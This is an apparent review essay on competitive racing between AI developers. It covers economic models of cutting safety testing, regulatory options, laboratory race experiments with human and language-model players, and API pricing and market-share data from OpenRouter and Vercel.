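*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first mathematical account of AI developers cutting safety to win a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

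Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

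Knowing more makes matters worse. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leading team chooses less safety the smaller its lead over the second. At *e* = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. But the modeled race happens once and pays nothing until it ends, whereas API developers earn income from each release and can respond to what their rivals do.

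*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously respond to each other. Each chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. A firm's profit grows at a rate *a* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate *b* as its rival's rises.

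The firms can race at full speed or advance together at the speed of safety knowledge, which the paper calls pacing. Let *h* be the rate at which disaster strikes during a race, averaged in a way that allows for growing risk. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms race. Even together, they gain more from faster growth than they lose through the risk.
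- If *h* lies between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *h* is 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. It races because it expects the other to race. If each firm expects the other to slow down when it does, both slow down without a law or a contract.

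Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier. If the risk is constant and *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.9. The firms gain safety knowledge by waiting, since neither can spend money to speed up the research.

### What rivals can see

This kind of restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. AI developers usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a head start of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react.

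When the risk is between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. For the constant risk of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate of 3 used above, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. These units don't translate into months, so the number only illustrates the mechanism. When the risk is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

Testing before release is part of this lag. A developer that tests a finished model privately for longer also hides it for longer, which could make rivals less willing to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

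An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that each of two firms develops at a constant speed until it stops permanently. If the firms observe each other perfectly, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm is slow enough to detect that the other has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which both continue until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

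Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets firms react to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut safety. When firms can change course, one that sees its rival slowing down has a reason to slow down too.

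*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by assuming that the race continues whatever one firm does. The paper considers a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Let *V* be the winner's prize, *I* the cost of the investment, *D* the damage a disaster would do to each firm and *p* the chance of avoiding one. The leader expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so it expects −(1 − *p*)*D*. The difference is

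*pV* − *I*.

The damage cancels out of the comparison. With *p* = 0.9, *V* = $100 billion and *I* = $20 billion, a firm does $70 billion better by leading, whether a disaster would cost it $1 billion or $1 trillion. If the firm believes its rival's system has only an 80% chance of being safe, the $1 trillion disaster adds another $100 billion to the advantage of leading. So a firm that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has more reason to race when a disaster would do more damage.

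This argument is hard to reject if holding back only gives a rival the lead, but it is no longer persuasive if holding back causes the rival to slow down too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. So the dispute is mainly about how rivals would respond, and knowing the size of the danger wouldn't settle it.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons for racing and quantify them. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that automates the programming of machine-learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the second stage sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

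Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted the delay. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For *N* labs, the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month:

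- 0.25 points come from discounting, since later income is worth less.
- 0.50 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If a rule set the same research share for all three labs, none could gain on the others, so only the first part would remain. In Gan's calculations, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for them jointly, they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance.

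The contest's share of this difference depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the full reduction. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. When Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, and the average is 44%.

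These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research. Gan then chose κ to make that split rational for the labs, so the 7.5 points are the value needed to explain the assumed speed.

The calculations are more useful for comparing policies. If only one lab adopts the jointly best research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they respond by going faster, so the risk falls only to 66%.

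Gan's model leaves out income from customers during the race, and its labs choose a research speed rather than a release date, so the results can't show how far API sales shorten testing. They suggest that a market in which customers readily move to a later model may be less dangerous in one respect. Easy switching shortens each lead, but it also makes finishing first matter less. If a head start counts for half as much, the risk under racing drops to 49%.

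### Whether customers pay for safety

Customers might correct part of the problem by paying more for models with fewer faults. A travel agency whose chatbot gives false legal advice about cancellations can lose business or face a penalty, so a safer model is worth more to it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines one provider that sells model access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money, while the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

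A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data from the provider and *k* is the amount from the firm itself. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task. The constant *b* sets how expensive accidents are, β sets how quickly more data prevents them, and *a* is the cost that remains with perfect training.

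The provider's data helps every customer at once, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through bargaining. It may therefore collect less data than would maximise the combined profits of the provider and its customers. Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges a subscription fee collects a quarter of the jointly best amount if ρ is 0.5, the two sides have equal bargaining power and customers also do some safety training.

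Charging by the token further reduces what the provider earns from a safer model. A token fee makes each sale more expensive for the customer, which then sells less. This costs the customer more than the provider gains, so they agree on a lower fee. With ten customers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider collects about 17% of the jointly best amount. API pricing could therefore reduce safety spending even without a race between developers.

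Total safety doesn't necessarily fall as a result. As long as the customers do some training themselves, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, but they waste resources because each repeats similar work. Competition leads customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer accidents can take business from the others.

Customers can't make up for missing tests in the same way when the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They rarely have access to a version of the model without its safeguards, and the victims would mostly be other people. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers faults such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce. The analysis also assumes a single provider, so no rival's release could shorten the testing. Customers' demand for safety is therefore a much stronger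 reason to expect developers to test for faults that customers notice than for rare disasters.

### Standards, waiting periods and taxes

A government could try to change these incentives directly. Qi compares several ways of doing so, with α = 0.7 and *r* = 0.1. Without any rule, the first release comes at time 0.38. A single firm would wait until 2.40, and the best date for society, counting the harm to outsiders, is 2.64.

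A minimum standard forbids release until a model reaches a set quality. If the regulator sets the standard at the quality that firms reach at date 2.64, both firms release then, because neither can gain by hurrying. The regulator must be able to define and measure the standard, and Qi notes that a vague one may in practice work as a delay. Since more capable models can be more dangerous, the regulator would also have to measure safety separately from general quality.

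A tax equal to the expected harm makes an unfinished model less profitable, but it delays the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78 because the first firm to release still gets 70% of the market. Qi calculates that the tax recovers 54% of the social loss from racing, but overestimates that loss by assuming that both firms release at 0.38. If the second firm waits until 2.40, as the payoffs imply, the loss without any rule is about half as large.

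Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. Under this rule, a firm announces a finished model and the regulator freezes it for a period Δ before the firm may sell it. Qi predicts that firms would announce exactly Δ earlier, release on the same date as before and sell a less developed model. The claim depends on the freeze, and Qi accepts that waiting periods could improve quality if firms could keep working during the review.

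Even with the freeze, the claim doesn't follow from the paper's own payoffs. A firm that announces at time *A* earns

e<sup>−*r*(*A* + Δ)</sup> × *q*(*A*) × *s*.

The wait multiplies the leader's and the follower's income by the same factor, e<sup>−*r*Δ</sup>, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. The first announcement therefore stays at 0.38. A wait of 0.19 moves the first release to 0.57 and leaves the quality of the model unchanged.

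Without a freeze, a short wait would have no effect, because a firm could announce at 0.19, keep improving the model and release it at 0.38 as before. Freezing the model prevents this and gives testers a fixed version to study. Neither calculation includes the faults testers might find, although finding faults is the usual reason for requiring a wait.

In Tsoy's game, requiring the provider to do a minimum amount of safety training never lowers total safety, although a very strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents increase safety spending but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies can increase both safety and profits, at public expense. These results assume perfect enforcement, which is more plausible for errors that customers see than for a dangerous ability that testers may miss.

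Developers could also agree to wait. In Qi's game, a promise moves the release to as late as time 2.40 if rivals can see and punish a breach, but a promise without consequences changes nothing. Gan expects labs to break a voluntary promise to slow down, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful when the shared danger is large enough and each firm can see what the other is building.

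A rule that covers only some developers can leave much of the pressure in place. In the example of the 16-week lead, a law requiring four more weeks of testing costs the developer about $6 million if its rival must obey it too. If the law doesn't cover the rival and the rival keeps its release date, the same requirement costs the developer $200 million.

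## Laboratory experiments on racing and safety

The theories of racing assume that each firm works out its best response to its rivals. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way, because the experimenters set the payoffs and record every choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to AI development.

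### A race between two players

The experimenters recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each player represented a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more points immediately, whatever the rival did:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
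|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% cap therefore had a 40% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a loser kept the points from each round no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

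The next table shows average earnings when neither player ever changes their choice.

| Player and rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Under the two higher caps, both players do much better if they both always choose Safe, but a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too.

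Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, a player who does this faces a 6.7% risk of a setback and earns 103 points on average under the 60% cap, compared with 10% and 99 points under the 90% cap. The higher cap therefore greatly reduces earnings from constant Unsafe play but barely changes the incentive to take a small lead.

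### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time under the 90% cap and 55.8% under the 60% cap, a difference that chance could easily explain.

They also expected players' willingness to take risks to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

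The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that players behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher under this cap, at 64.0%, and the difference from each of the other caps is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% cap and 23% of those under the 60% cap, and the experiments took place at different times. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between caps are no longer significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a larger personal risk makes people more careful.

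### How players responded to their rivals

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with each factor. A positive coefficient means Unsafe becomes more likely. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Basic model | With interactions | With interactions and first choice |
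|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was Unsafe | **0.863** | **0.640** | **0.607** |
| Player's last choice was Unsafe | 0.022 | −0.173 | −0.193 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.106 | −0.238 | **−0.296** |
| Each step ahead, extra effect if player's last choice was Unsafe | – | **0.448** | **0.466** |
| Player's first choice was Unsafe | – | – | 0.217 |

The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rivals' choices. By the basic estimate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. So players were safer after a rival had been safe, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's theory that firms can slow down together.

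The evidence on falling behind is less consistent. In the models with interactions, leaders chose Unsafe less often when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the result is significant only in the model that includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 without it). Leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe if they had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe (the coefficients add up to 0.170). The basic model also has a positive coefficient for being ahead, though it isn't significant at the 5% level. One possible reason is that frequent Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, which could hide a tendency to take risks when behind.

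Even if a player's position in the race reliably affects their choices, fear of losing might explain little of the effect. Losers can't suffer a setback, and Unsafe earns a player 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whichever the rival chooses. A player with no hope of catching up should therefore choose Unsafe every time. By contrast, a company that comes second with a badly tested AI model can still face lawsuits and lose customers.

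Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than a successful registered prediction. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can try many combinations of factors, and some will look significant by chance. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, warn that presenting such findings as if they had been predicted creates overconfidence and makes false results more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han label their findings as exploratory, but they state the least stable one as a fact in their title.

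The effect of the rival's choice also weakens in the preregistered type of regression. That model allows some pairs to choose Unsafe more often than others overall, and it gives a coefficient of 0.282, just short of significance (p = 0.057). The model may understate the effect, because players copying each other would itself make some pairs choose Unsafe more often than others. Neither regression can establish causation, since both players' choices depend on what has already happened in their race.

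### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game and compared them with 340 of the human players. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 records of play per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates were 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini Flash models.

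The "extreme policies" in the paper's full title are narrow patterns of play that differ from model to model. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' records into 11 groups by their sequences of choices and positions. People appeared in every group, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly Safe ones. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% therefore comes from switching between two fixed behaviours, not from usually taking a moderate risk.

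A model that chooses Unsafe as often as people do may still be responding to different things. The rival's last choice best predicted what people did next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. Instructions could also affect a model's choices more than the game itself did. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

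It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. In a repeated game, one such mistake can affect every later round.

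The researchers also ran races among three, four and five companies, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. More competitors did not steadily increase risk-taking, but the number of companies wasn't the only thing that changed. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe, each of them earns

4/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1

in that round. With two companies, both earn 1 point when both are Safe. With five, each loses 0.2 points when all are Safe, whereas each earns 0.8 when all are Unsafe. Larger races therefore made Safe play unprofitable from round to round, so these results can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

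### Experiments that varied competition

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had no comparison group of players without rivals, and the prize for winning was always the same, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some players might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more in every round.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019) compared play with and without competition in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, a study of scientific research. University students saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. Before guessing, they could turn over tiles at a rate of one per second. Without competition, they gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each wrong guess. In the competitive version, they played against the recorded performance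 of an earlier participant and could score only if that person hadn't already guessed correctly.

Students who faced a competitor turned over fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. The study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed its predictions and methods before the main data collection, which gives the result more weight than an exploratory one. The task is also closer to the decision to cut testing, because participants chose how much to find out before committing to a guess.

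In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem to turn over each tile, so they could gather information faster by working harder. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made students work harder, though the result was inconclusive. An AI developer can similarly speed up some tests by spending more. But a developer can still earn money after releasing second, while a student who was beaten to a correct answer got nothing.

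*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) also found that competition made people act sooner. Participants could wait for an investment opportunity to become more valuable, but the first to invest took the entire payoff. They invested at much lower values when they had competitors than when they had the opportunity to themselves. This supports the basic mechanism in theories of early release, at least when the winner takes everything.

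Results from a single experiment may depend heavily on its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran them all with a total of 18,123 participants. Most of the tests measured cheating, generosity or donations to charity. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied between designs by about twice that amount. If these effects follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of designs.

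### From players to companies

In the race game, the setback affects only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from a badly tested AI model can fall on outsiders. The experiment didn't test whether players would be more careful if their Unsafe choices could cost strangers money, or less careful because they wouldn't pay for the damage themselves.

Players also knew the exact odds, because the screen showed their accumulated risk in every round. AI developers don't know how dangerous a release would be, which is part of why they test models. A developer under pressure can stop testing before it finds a problem, or persuade itself that an ambiguous result is good enough. The students in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment faced a simple form of this uncertainty, but a wrong guess cost them only 15 cents.

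The participants in all these experiments made their decisions alone and for small sums, whereas an AI company's decision to release a model involves executives, safety staff, lawyers and often a board. Competition may affect a company more than it affects a participant, because a company that falls behind can lose investors and employees as well as sales. But it may affect a company less, because people inside it can object to a release and large customers can refuse to use a model they don't trust.

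## What API usage records and buyer surveys show

These experiments had competing participants but did not include customers. In the real market, customers decide how much a better model is worth to them, and the companies that pass their requests to models record which models they choose. Researchers can use these records to test the first two links of the argument, that customers pay for a capability lead and that leads are short.

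### Who keeps the records

Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and combined them with Microsoft's data on firms that buy models through its Azure cloud service. The OpenRouter token counts cover 2025, and the Azure data run from July 2023 to June 2025. They compared models using the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which combines eight benchmarks into one score between 0 and 1.

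OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of their recent tokens. Azure's customers are more established, but during the study they mainly had OpenAI's models to choose from. Neither source covers companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fradkin also works for Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and two of the other researchers work for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

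In OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They couldn't read the requests, so they relied on software that sorted a 0.25% sample by topic. Some of them work at OpenRouter and the others at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

More recent figures come from Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) covers April 2026, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. Vercel values all spending at list prices, so its figures don't reflect negotiated discounts. Its reports also advise customers to use many models, which Vercel profits from.

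The market has grown quickly, so the 2025 data come from a much smaller one. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The share of tokens sent by agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish one task, rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026.

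### How fast prices fall

Demirer and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of capability. The price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, halving about every ten weeks. A job that cost $10 at the start would have cost one cent at the end.

The 1,000-fold price drop came from other models becoming as good as GPT-4 and selling for less. GPT-4 itself still cost about $34 per million tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' 2025 data. Epoch AI, a research group, found in March 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

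Other measures show much slower price declines because they don't hold capability fixed, and this year's cheap model is usually far better than last year's. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones.

Developers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Weighted by use, 0.9% of closed-model prices on OpenRouter changed in a given week, compared with 10.5% of open-weight prices. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet, it kept the price almost the same. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theory, in which a developer sets its price at launch and then loses customers as rivals improve, but not the worked example in which a leader cuts its price as its lead shrinks.

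Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of the same open-weight model, whereas in Bertrand's price war they would all charge the same. Faster hosts tended to charge more. The researchers had no data on the hosts' costs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is profit.

As better models became cheaper in 2025, customers bought better models instead of paying less per token. The average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens. That year, the capability score of the model that processed the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

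That pattern broke in the summer of 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June, then fell 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August. By August, it was about a fifth lower than in April. Vercel calculates that the July price would have been almost unchanged if customers had kept using June's mix of models, so July's fall came from customers moving work to cheaper models.

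In July, a quarter of the larger teams on the gateway cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and another quarter increased theirs by at least 20%. The teams that cut costs had typically been paying well above the average, and those whose costs rose had typically been paying below it.

### Programming, translation and role-play

In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went through models that scored 0.6 or less. Customers had decided that the best model wasn't worth its price for most work.

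The models customers used for programming were the closest to the frontier, with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Programmers on OpenRouter also switched from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, while customers with marketing and trivia tasks were still using an older Gemini model.

Programmers also paid for the model they preferred. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied. In July 2026, Anthropic collected over 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars it costs to generate.

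Translators paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. A model with a mid-range score can already translate most texts well enough, so a more capable one adds little.

More than half of all open-weight tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' data came from role-play, in which a user talks with a fictional character or writes a story with the model. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late November. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that one reason besides price that role-players like open-weight models is that these often have fewer content filters.

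The theory also predicts that customers pay the largest premiums where mistakes are expensive. The text of Vercel's first report supports this, but its April figures don't. Back-office agents, which process documents and payments, among other tasks, accounted for 15% of tokens but only 6% of spending, which would make them one of the cheapest uses per token. In June they accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending, which made them the most expensive. Vercel may have swapped the April figures, since it also reports that 71% of back-office tokens that month went to Anthropic, whose models cost far more than average.

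Legal work is a clearer exception. Legal errors can be very costly, yet customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, even less than for translation. Perhaps these customers were sorting large numbers of documents for a person to check later. The cost of a mistake raises what a customer will pay for a model only if nobody checks the model's answer afterward.

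### Which models a new release replaces

Demirer and colleagues also looked at how use of existing models changed in the 20 days before and after a major release. If developers win customers from rivals with each new model, the rivals' token volume should fall when it is released.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. The release barely affected use of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Claude 4 Sonnet likewise mainly displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pattern continued in 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet line's tokens on Vercel's gateway in its first full month, although customers could still choose the older versions.

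Other releases seem to have added new use without replacing much. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not the most capable model, quickly gained many tokens without a visible drop elsewhere. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week in August 2025, partly because a popular coding application offered it for free, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend.

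These findings weaken the simple argument about release dates. If a new Sonnet takes over the old one's work at the same price, a month's delay costs Anthropic very little during that month, which is an example of Arrow's replacement effect.

But 20 days may be too short to see customers leave for a rival. Leading AI companies lost market share quickly in 2025. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens reached 50% early in the year, before Google overtook it with just over 40%, and xAI took much of both companies' business from late August. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most popular models but had almost no use by December. A new Sonnet may therefore be worth a lot to Anthropic because it keeps customers who would otherwise have left over the following months, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

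This before-and-after comparison can also give a wrong result if something else changes at the same time, such as a large application joining OpenRouter in the week of a launch.

Fradkin also noticed that OpenRouter customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, even though Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers may have valued something the benchmark doesn't measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude. Either way, a developer can fall behind in published scores without immediately losing its customers.

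### GPT-4.5, a larger model without enough of a lead

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, its standard model. At these prices, summarising a 40,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens would have cost $3.30 with GPT-4.5 and 12 cents with GPT-4o.

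OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's for 57% of everyday questions and 63% of professional ones. To justify choosing GPT-4.5, a customer would have needed to value that improvement at more than $3 per contract. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. It also announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower cost.

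GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive models in OpenAI's API, lasted less than five months before OpenAI replaced it with a cheaper model. This is imprecise evidence of demand, because OpenAI had offered GPT-4.5 as a preview and never promised to keep it. The model also used a lot of computing power that OpenAI could use elsewhere.

Sales of other very expensive models follow a similar pattern. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about $2. Customers used nearly 3,000 times as many tokens from Claude and spent about 160 times as much on it, although GPT-5 Pro had only recently come out.

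Customers will pay for an expensive model, but only if it does noticeably more for them than the next model down. Claude Fable 5, an expensive model that Anthropic released in June 2026, accounted for 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway in July, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Open-weight models gain tokens faster than money

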